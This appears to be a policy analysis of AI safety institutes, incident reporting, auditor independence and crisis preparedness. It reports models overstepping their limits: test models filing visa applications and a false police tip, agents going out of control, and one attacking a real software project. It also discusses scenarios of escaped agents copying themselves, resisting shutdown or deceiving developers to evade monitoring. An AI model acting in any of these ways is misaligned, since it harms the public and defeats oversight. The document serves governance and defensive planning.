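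| White House statement, October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | "Immediately" | Not specified |

The EU Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines for doing so. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights, ten days for a death, and 15 for other serious harms. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

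California's training-compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, and its definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

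Large developers that break California's law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York will fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Bad publicity would probably hurt a company with tens of billions in revenue more than these fines.

In October 2026 the White House announced a much wider reporting duty. Anthropic had discovered in late September that its models had misused government and other systems, and it disclosed the details in the second week of October. One test model had submitted 20 US visa applications through the State Department's public website, and a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that none of the visa applications were processed and that nobody had hacked the department's systems.

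These incidents don't easily fit California's definition, since they caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm. They don't clearly meet the EU's either. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, nonetheless said that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that refused.

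The White House has announced a mandate but has not yet shown how it would enforce it. The task force based its demand partly on a memorandum with AI companies, and the accord that six of them signed on 29 September was voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Companies will probably report serious incidents anyway, because hiding one from this White House would be very risky. It is less certain that they will report less serious ones, since the statement doesn't define an incident.

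A usable definition can take years to develop. In 2022, the US Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

Who receives the reports also affects what the institutes know. In the EU, the AI Office receives them and can use them to decide what to test next. None of the American rules in the table names CAISSI as the recipient, and NIST's guidance on incidents is voluntary, so CAISSI may have to learn about the same event from the news or from a company that chooses to share the information.

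### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

People are often more candid with an examiner who can't punish them. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes and near-misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over running the scheme. An AI company may likewise be more willing to show an institute a half-finished model, or a worrying result it doesn't yet understand, if the institute can't fine the company over it.

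Candour also helps with access. The law can force a company to provide a model, but it's much harder to force an engineer to tell the evaluators they're looking in the wrong place.

A tester with no legal powers can also move faster. UK AISI can publish a preliminary finding and correct it a month later. A regulator that restricts a product needs evidence good enough for a court and must give the company a chance to respond. Khan points out that American agencies must also consult the public and give reasons when they revise binding rules. UK AISI has repeatedly replaced its cyber tests as models have become too capable for them. If each test had legal force, a new one might be obsolete before the consultation on it ended.

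There is also a scientific argument for separating testing from regulation. Once a score can block a product, the company has a reason to dispute the score or to train the model to land just below the threshold. If the regulator has already enforced that threshold, it has a reason to defend it. A body that only measures can more easily admit that its test was wrong.

But the aviation example doesn't support testing without enforcement. NASA could promise pilots a sympathetic hearing because the FAA could still ground unsafe aircraft on other evidence. Britain and the United States have set up something like NASA's scheme for frontier AI without anything like the FAA. Voluntary access also works best with cooperative companies, and the developer that most needs an outside test may decline it.

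The main argument for combining the two roles is that nobody has to act on a warning from an institute that lacks enforcement powers. In the example above, the launch could go ahead even if the evaluators were right about the hospitals. An enforcer that does its own testing would also understand the evidence without waiting for another agency to share it. The AI Office has this advantage, at least in principle.

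OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes a federal law that would make CAISSI (then CAISI) the government's main institution for frontier safety. Companies would have to submit their most capable models to it for testing before release. However, the institute could not block a launch, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead.

This would stop companies from refusing to take part, but Khan argues that it would bind them only as far as the institute could keep up. Suppose the law allowed 30 days, and three companies submitted models in the same week. An institute with enough staff for one thorough evaluation would have to do one properly or all three badly. Either way, the companies could release their models on day 31. Khan adds that there are still no agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI speeding up its own development, two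 of the risks the plan is meant to address. OpenAI proposes that the institute develop these methods with the companies it tests.

Some people see the lack of a veto as the plan's best feature. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, favoured mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency because he thought this would keep it from turning into a licensing system. In remarks quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he worried that the classified process in Trump's order might become a licensing system in practice. The later dispute over the secret framework makes his concern look reasonable, because companies that can't see the criteria may treat every request as an order.

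Eight days after OpenAI's plan, according to Khan, Anthropic instead proposed a testing system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Warnings would then be enforceable, but mistakes would do more harm, since a faulty test could keep a useful product off the market or lead the government to approve a dangerous one.

OpenAI strengthened its own request in September, after several of its agents had gone out of control. In a statement quoted by Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), it argued that AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" and incident reporting among OpenAI's demands. Such gates would do little unless someone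 could delay or block a release, so the important detail is who would have that power.

The EU's law connects testing with enforcement in a more modest way. An independent scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel has no power over companies, but its alert can lead the Commission to investigate. Britain and the United States could copy this without turning their institutes into regulators. If an institute found a severe danger, a named minister or agency would have, say, three days to restrict the release or explain in writing why not. Companies would become somewhat more guarded with the institute, since its findings would have consequences. Limiting the rule to the most severe findings would reduce this effect, and routine tests could remain as informal as they are today.

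## How independent are the institutes of governments and AI companies?

Requiring ministers to answer an institute's warnings does little good if the institute can't issue them. Suppose the evaluators who found the hospital-attacking model on Monday need an official's permission to tell anyone outside government, and that official has spent the year promising voters that American AI is safe. The hospitals may hear nothing before the launch. Or the evaluators may be free to speak, but nobody with the power to act listens. Even a warning that reaches the right people may fail if they suspect the motives behind it. A hospital manager won't disconnect a system that patients rely on because of a finding that seems intended to help the developer's rival.

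An institute can lose its independence to the companies it tests or to the politicians it works for. The companies control access to the models and employ most of the experts. Politicians choose the director, set the budget and can decide what the institute publishes.

### Dependence on the companies

UK AISI and CAISI both test unreleased models by agreement with the companies, so a company that dislikes one report can decline the next test. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding to keep its access, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a change because it would be made in a draft.

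Evaluators see trade secrets and unfixed security flaws, and a company can reasonably ask for a confidentiality clause that covers both. For an ordinary flaw, a few weeks of silence while engineers repair it does more good than harm. In an emergency, the same clause could stop an institute from warning a power company that attackers are already using the flaw. The agreement therefore needs an exception for urgent danger, and the institute should decide when it applies.

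The institutes also recruit from the companies, since few other people know how to test a frontier model. Paul Christiano, the American institute's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026. People like him know where a developer's weak points are likely to be. They may also have friends at the company, or hope to return there for a much higher salary. Rules on shareholdings and on who may test a former employer's models can reduce these conflicts of interest. But a job at an AI company can make someone a political target, as happened at the American institute in April 2026.

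### CAISSI and the White House

That month the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to run CAISSI (then CAISI), but he lasted four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the administration had declared it a supply chain risk. Chris Fall replaced Burns, and a Commerce spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership".

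At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, when The Information reported it, citing a senior Commerce official. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises that report.

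In May the institute announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the institute had been following instructions while the White House worked out its June order on model reviews.

White House officials, including Cairncross, then told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, adds that the officials were increasingly worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Those worries are a legitimate reason to withhold some details, but they don't explain why the institute couldn't publish a summary without the dangerous parts. A White House spokeswoman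 said only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter dated 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that its reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns, the missing agreements and the block on reports.

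The halt was narrower than ABC News suggested in November, when it carried an Associated Press (AP) report that the institute had stopped publishing its research. In July the institute published NIST's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (2026), followed by its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. NIST's list of the institute's publications also includes a later assessment of GLM-5.3 and guidance on handling incidents. But the list shows no assessment of an American model after June. Khanna also pointed to reports that the newer assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which Trump's own AI plan had told the institute to study.

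That CAISSI publishes assessments of only some models matters in a crisis, because the most capable models are American. A hospital can read CAISSI's assessment of GLM-5.3, but for GPT-6.2 Astra it has to rely on assessments by the British institute or OpenAI.

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

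Commerce also weakened a more general protection. On 19 August it issued a new department-wide scientific integrity policy that dropped its earlier commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter comes from a critic of the administration and concerns census and economic statistics. However, NIST is part of Commerce, so its evaluators may now have less written policy to cite if a superior wants a finding changed.

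On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. On 8 November the AP reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who feared repercussions for current staff.

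Both stories rely on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear whether the three officials have formally moved. But a White House official gave the reason for the plan, so the administration doesn't seem to be hiding its aim. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, and instead pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

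### Could closeness to the president help?

Some people told the AP that it could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in early summer support the claim about prominence. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Fall was reportedly briefed on the Anthropic model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

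An institute deep inside the Commerce Department had the evidence but wasn't close enough to the people making the decision. In an emergency lasting hours, direct contact with the president's staff would be very valuable.

CAISSI's funding is still limited. It receives $10 million a year from Congress, plus a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. At Zero Energy's prices, one search for a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs would cost a twentieth of the yearly appropriation. An institute that can't afford such a test may have to ask the developer for free computing power, which would make it more dependent on the company.

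An institute's closeness to government becomes dangerous when the officials who hear its warnings also decide whether anyone else hears them. Cairncross was one of the two people Lutnick invited to run the institute and one of those who told it to stop publishing. If he disagreed with a finding, the staff would have no obvious way to share it without his approval. CAISSI's experts could brief the White House daily without this problem if they kept the right to publish safety warnings on their own authority.

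A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the institute's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make the institute harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The bill alone would not stop a president from removing another director after four days, so a fixed term for directors would also help.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

The administration has meanwhile asked the companies to check themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on frontier models:

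1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and should keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

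The White House's accord with the AI industry creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. On the same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord does say that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

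The companies' promises at first had no dates, but in early December they agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board review. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work, and a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check.

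Good auditors would complement an institute. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, while an auditor working inside OpenAI could follow a model through months of training. The auditor could find out whether anyone had switched off the monitoring over a weekend, or whether engineers had fixed last month's fault. CAISSI is too small to do this at six companies, and no law lets its staff enter their offices.

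But the company chooses the auditor and pays it. Financial auditing has long had the same problem. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors have no such supervisor. Under the accord they report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires them to tell the government about an emergency.

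Company auditors could also unintentionally weaken CAISSI. A company that refuses a voluntary government test today looks as if it has something to hide, but next year it could say that its auditor has already done the testing. This would be worse for the public, because the auditor would report privately to the company's board, and a hospital, for example, would get no warning of any danger the auditor found.

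The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make the two kinds of checking support each other. CAISSI would license and oversee private auditors, and frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. The draft would also authorise $100 million for CAISSI, but the representatives had not introduced it as a bill by July. Even without a law, the Super Intelligence Force could ask the six companies to have their auditors send any severe finding to CAISSI and the board at the same time.

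### Is UK AISI better protected?

UK AISI has more money and publishes more than CAISSI, but its legal position is hardly stronger. The funding figures in the table are approximate. The AP puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISSI's, while Transformer, which also counts the federal loan, puts it at almost six times.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10–15 million | Roughly $80–90 million |
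| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff |
| Place in government | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Interim director appointed in September 2025 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Reports on American models | None listed since June 2026 | Yes, most recently on GPT-6.2 Astra |
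| Founding statute | None | None |

British ministers created the institute without an act of Parliament, and they can change it the same way, as Peter Kyle did when he narrowed its remit in 2025. Kyle had said in late 2024 that a planned AI bill would turn the institute into a separate body at arm's length from ministers, but it is still part of his old department.

UK AISI also has very close ties to the top of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These links seem to have given it more influence across government than CAISSI has, without stopping it from publishing. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISSI. CAISSI may have reported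 some privately, and the companies choose what to list, but outsiders can at least see that the British tests had some effect.

UK AISI has also disclosed that an agent it was testing attacked a real software project. This disclosure makes the institute more believable when it reports on others' failures.

UK AISI has had an easier time than CAISI because the leading models come from American companies, so a bad result rarely embarrasses a British minister. It would be in a harder position if it made a severe finding about a model that the government had just bought for the health service, or about a company that was considering a large investment in Britain. UK AISI's department is responsible for attracting such investment. In July 2025 the department signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in British data centres and the sharing of technical information with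 the institute.

Britain already has a model for protecting official experts from this kind of pressure. The Treasury funds the Office for Budget Responsibility, but a 2011 law gives the office complete discretion over how it carries out its work, so it can publish forecasts that chancellors often dislike. Parliament could give UK AISI the same freedom over its safety findings, and ministers would still decide what to do about them.

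## Why build this capacity before an incident occurs?

Independence helps an institute give honest warnings, but a government also has to be able to act on them. The argument for building that ability early has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Prevention will sometimes fail.
2. A good response needs expertise, access to models and trust between organisations, which take months or years to build.
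3. An AI incident may unfold in hours.
4. Governments therefore have to build the capacity to respond before an incident occurs.

Few people dispute that prevention will sometimes fail. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that even 99% reliable prevention will probably let something through. For example, if safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous events and 100 independent events occurred in a year, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Mengesha still considers prevention the best investment against the very worst outcomes. But AI companies' safety policies already concentrate on it, so extra effort may now do more good if it goes into handling failures.

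Expertise takes time to build. UK AISI took about two years to grow from some 30 technical researchers to more than 100 technical staff, and five months to build a single cyber range. A new team would also have to negotiate access to models and find out whom to call at each developer. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that incident-reporting laws rest on the assumption that the recipient can trace the cause, contain the damage and repair it. If a company reports within 24 hours that one of its agents has escaped, but nobody in the government can interpret the company's logs, the short deadline achieves little.

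Computer attacks can spread within hours. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in one day, without AI. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through UK AISI's hardest cyber range took a little over five hours.

Suppose the harm from an escaped agent doubles every 12 hours. If officials spend three days settling who is in charge, the harm doubles six times, and £1 million of damage becomes £64 million. These numbers are invented, and real growth would slow once the agent ran out of computers it could reach. If the harm doubled every two weeks instead, the same three days would add only about 16%. Preparation is therefore most valuable for incidents that spread fast, and governments have more time to improvise with slow ones.

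Other fields learned to respond to emergencies mostly by living through them. Mengesha mentions the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the nuclear industry's scale for classifying accidents, which spares engineers from arguing over terms during an emergency. Both took decades to develop. Mengesha doubts that governments can learn to respond to AI emergencies the same way, because the early accidents could be too severe and leave too little time to respond.

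### What earlier crises suggest

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, looks for lessons in three past crises. Wilkinson and colleagues believe that the United States and China put national advantage first, so binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. They conclude that governments should prepare to use that moment well. They call this approach second-best and stress that they don't want a crisis to happen.

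The first case is the financial crisis of 2007–08. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared, and banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries lent emergency money, guaranteed banks and organised bailouts. Governments then built on institutions they already had. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for economic policy, and an existing forum of financial authorities became the Financial Stability Board. The Basel III agreement set stricter capital requirements for banks. Poorer countries also suffered, but they had little say in the new rules.

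WannaCry did some of its worst damage in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It encrypted files at about a third of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and cost the NHS £92 million. Some trusts shut down systems as a precaution because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. Private companies led the first response, together with the National Cyber Security Centre, which was less than a year old. On the evening of the attack, an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The British government later centralised its response to cyber crises. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

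The COVID-19 pandemic is a warning about what happens when countries fail to coordinate in a crisis. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency in January 2020, but it couldn't make governments follow its advice. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, while China imposed strict quarantines. Governments blamed each other for the outbreak and competed for vaccines.

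Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions at once. The table lists the conditions and summarises how each crisis compares.

| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric harm: the major powers suffer alike | Banks failed and credit froze in all major economies | The program spread at random around the world | All countries suffered, but governments put national interests first |
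| Existing institutions | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | The NCSC in Britain, but no international equivalent | The WHO, already weak and without powers of enforcement |
| Epistemic clarity: people agree on what is happening and why | Experts understood how bank failures spread | A known flaw with a known fix | Disputes about the virus's origin and about expert advice |
| Concentrated authority: someone can decide quickly | Officials used emergency powers | The NCSC's expertise gave it authority in Britain | Each government decided for itself |

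Three cases can suggest what to look for, but they can't prove that these conditions produce a good response. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the crises to illustrate different kinds of response, and say the study is not a comprehensive audit. Because the financial crisis met all four conditions, we can't tell from it which ones mattered. Perhaps frightened governments would have cooperated in 2008 even with weaker institutions. A better test would check whether governments that had prepared did better across a long list of crises, chosen without regard to how they ended.

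COVID-19 also complicates the case for building capacity early. The WHO was more than 70 years old when the pandemic began and had a legal procedure for declaring emergencies, but it still failed to coordinate the response. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this failure partly to the WHO's lack of enforcement powers, a weakness that most AI safety institutes share.

The study measures success mainly by the rules and institutions that came out of each crisis, but on the first night a minister needs to limit the damage. For that purpose, the trusts that shut down their own systems may be the most useful evidence in the study. Prompt advice from a body they had confidence in could have spared them some of the disruption. That body would have needed to know how the attack worked and how to reach every trust.

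Governments can't control whether an AI crisis hurts the United States and China equally, but they can work on the other three conditions. An institute could contribute most to epistemic clarity, because people can't agree on what a model did until someone competent has examined it. Wilkinson and colleagues go further and propose giving institutes a formal role in crises and setting up emergency diplomatic channels.

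### Why does preparedness get too little money?

Mengesha's explanation is that preparedness benefits many, but its costs fall on a few. Suppose a developer could spend £5 million on a standby team to contain an escaped agent. The team would prevent an expected £50 million of harm, spread evenly across 100 organisations, including the developer. The total benefit would be ten times the cost, but the developer's share would be only £500,000. It would rather spend the money on its next model and hope that somebody else pays for the team.

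Companies have other reasons to hold back. A precise plan limits what managers can do later and leaves them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. A plan also needs staff to watch for warning signs and update the triggers for action. If the funding runs out, they check only occasionally and can't give early warning. Triggers that are too sensitive cause false alarms, which make people take the next warning less seriously.

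Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avoid a shared catastrophe by jointly contributing enough money. When they didn't know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who would have preferred to cooperate. AI companies and governments are in a similar position, since they disagree about which abilities are dangerous and can't see how the others plan to react.

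A government can solve part of this problem by paying for preparedness out of taxes. But it faces a version of the same problem, because a British team that contained an escaped AI agent would also protect people in France and Japan, who had paid nothing. Voters are also unlikely to reward a minister for preventing a disaster.

Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It might find, for instance, that a cloud provider planned to wait for a government order before cutting off a customer, while the government planned to wait for the provider to act. Mengesha concedes that organisations might file impressive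 plans they couldn't or wouldn't carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of these, although a company could still back out when a real response became expensive.

The best available survey of national preparedness fits Mengesha's explanation, though it can't confirm it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. The organisation is based in Beijing, and Chinese and British researchers led the study together. They found relatively stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks in about two-thirds of the countries, but for responding to incidents in only around 40%, or roughly ten countries. To qualify on response, a country needed all of the following:

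- an emergency plan or response procedure that covers AI;
- arrangements for coordination between agencies, a review after an incident, or a record of restoring or correcting a system;
- a record since 2024 of an emergency exercise with an AI scenario or of handling a real AI incident.

At most seven of the countries, fewer than 30%, had relatively stable arrangements for cross-border warnings and joint exercises. A country could reach that level only if it had taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024.

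The percentages don't show how many countries have a plan or have held an exercise, because each rating combines several requirements. A country with a poor plan and a single exercise might qualify, while one with a detailed but untested plan might not. The researchers also warn that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it. Governments often keep emergency plans secret, so the real numbers may be higher, though a secret plan is of little use on the first day to hospitals and power companies that have never seen it.

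### How can governments plan for a crisis they can't predict?

Britain's pandemic plan before COVID-19 was designed for influenza. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could pass on. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) criticised officials for focusing on influenza alone when they should also have considered other pathogens, such as coronaviruses.

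AI planners could easily repeat this mistake. The best tests and the most dramatic recent results concern hacking, so a government might rehearse a cyberattack every year and then face a laboratory accident caused by an AI system. The British government's method for ranking risks makes this more likely because it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. For a kind of event that has never happened, any estimate of that likelihood may be little better than a guess.

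Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, a method that defence and emergency planners already use. Planners ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without first deciding which crisis is most likely. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented servers tonight. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let it shut the servers down, even if they have no idea how likely the event is. The method has four steps:

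1. Planners collect varied scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features. For cyber threats, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have access to the AI, and whether it acts without human approval. Three such features give 2^3, or eight, combinations, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each one.
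2. They list capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models".
3. They assess every capability in every scenario. Three yes-or-no questions, or gates, come first. Does the scenario create a need for this capability? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? Planners then rate the capability's effectiveness and the side effects of using it, each from 1 to 3.
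4. They apply a decision rule, which picks out the capabilities that best fit a government's priorities.

The first step is meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever worries them at the time. An earlier national list of capabilities in the United States leaned towards terrorism because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it involved terrorism.

The "no-regret" rule looks for capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing severe harm. Let *A* be 1 if a capability is applicable in a scenario and 0 if it isn't. Let *E* be its effectiveness and *X* its side effects, which the paper calls externalities. The no-regret score of a capability *c* is then

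score(*c*) = the number of scenarios *s* in which *A*(*c*, *s*) = 1, *E*(*c*, *s*) ≥ 2 and *X*(*c*, *s*) ≤ 2

The table applies the rule to one capability, cutting off a model that is already running. The scenarios and ratings are invented.

| Scenario | *A* | *E* | *X* | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An escaped agent is running on rented servers | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Criminals are running an open-weight model on their own computers | 1 | 1 | 1 | No, because the government can't reach the model |
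| A faulty update makes a medical model give wrong doses at a few hospitals | 1 | 3 | 3 | No, because hundreds of other hospitals depend on the model |
| A company's chatbot is helping someone plan a chemical attack | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The capability scores 2 out of 4. A government that cared only about decisive measures could require *E* = 3 and keep the limit on side effects, and then only the escaped agent would count. A government that worried most about side effects could require *X* = 1, and only the chatbot would count. Planners can change the rule without repeating the assessment.

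The name "no-regret" is too strong. Mengesha and colleagues describe such a capability as useful in any future and never backfiring, but the formula counts only the scenarios where it helps. It does not subtract for harm, such as that to the hospitals that would lose a model they rely on. It also does not compare prices, because any purely financial or operational cost gets the lowest rating for side effects. A government would still have to check for serious harm in individual scenarios and decide what it could afford.

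### What did the pilot find?

Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities and tested the method on 13 of them. They did the ratings themselves, with no more than two raters per capability. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. If a larger study confirms this, governments could start work on coordination before they agree on how likely each crisis is or how much risk to accept.

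But coordination rarely solved the problem by itself. Mobilizing institutions was decisive in just 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models was decisive in 32%, more than any other measure. An institute that spends all its preparation time on contact lists and meetings may therefore still be unable to stop an incident.

Loss of control was the most demanding class. Some of its scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no realistic substitute for any of them. If a government has an independent 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, its chance of having all 12 is 0.9^12, or about 28%. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". That seems too pessimistic, since shutting down half the servers an agent is using may still gain time, even if it doesn't end the incident.

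The team says that the study is underpowered and that it isn't strongly committed to the results. The numbers are meant to illustrate the method. Ratings of effectiveness are informed guesses where no government has ever acted, and a different team would have written different scenarios. The pilot estimates what a government would need, not what any actual government has. At this stage, the questions are more useful to a minister than the scores, and the full list of 65 capabilities could serve as a checklist.

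### Could existing agencies do the job?

Governments already have cyber agencies, health agencies and emergency planners. The UK government assigns a lead department to plan for each risk in its national assessment. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which covers the risks of open-weight models, recommends putting AI response teams inside existing security, cyber and biosecurity agencies. Governments could also add biosecurity to the cyber exercises they already run.

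Adding new bodies can make a response worse. The Covid inquiry found that the large number of institutions and structures involved had complicated emergency planning, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts. If an AI institute, a cyber agency and a technology ministry all believe they are in charge, they may spend the first days of an incident disputing who leads.

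Existing agencies can probably do most of the work of handling cyberattacks. They know the hospitals and power companies they would have to warn, and they are already adapting to AI. MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026) reports that the British government sees frontier AI as increasing the speed and scale of attacks and intends to publish a national plan in response.

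The pilot suggests that existing agencies would struggle more with loss of control than with cyber or biological threats. Mengesha and colleagues compared what each scenario called for with what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 36% for cyber threats and 38% for biological ones, but 57% for concentration of power and 62% for loss of control. These figures come from the same few raters, so the exact numbers mean little, but the order is plausible. A cyber agency knows how to remove an intruder from a network but has much less practice at working out whether an AI agent will resist being shut down, or whether another copy is running elsewhere.

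Experts borrowed from AI companies would fill part of the gap, as private firms did when they led the first response to WannaCry. But in a loss-of-control incident, the company with the best experts may also have caused the problem. Even if its engineers were honest, the company would have a commercial reason to call the incident minor. An institute's staff could check the company's account and explain it to the agency in charge.

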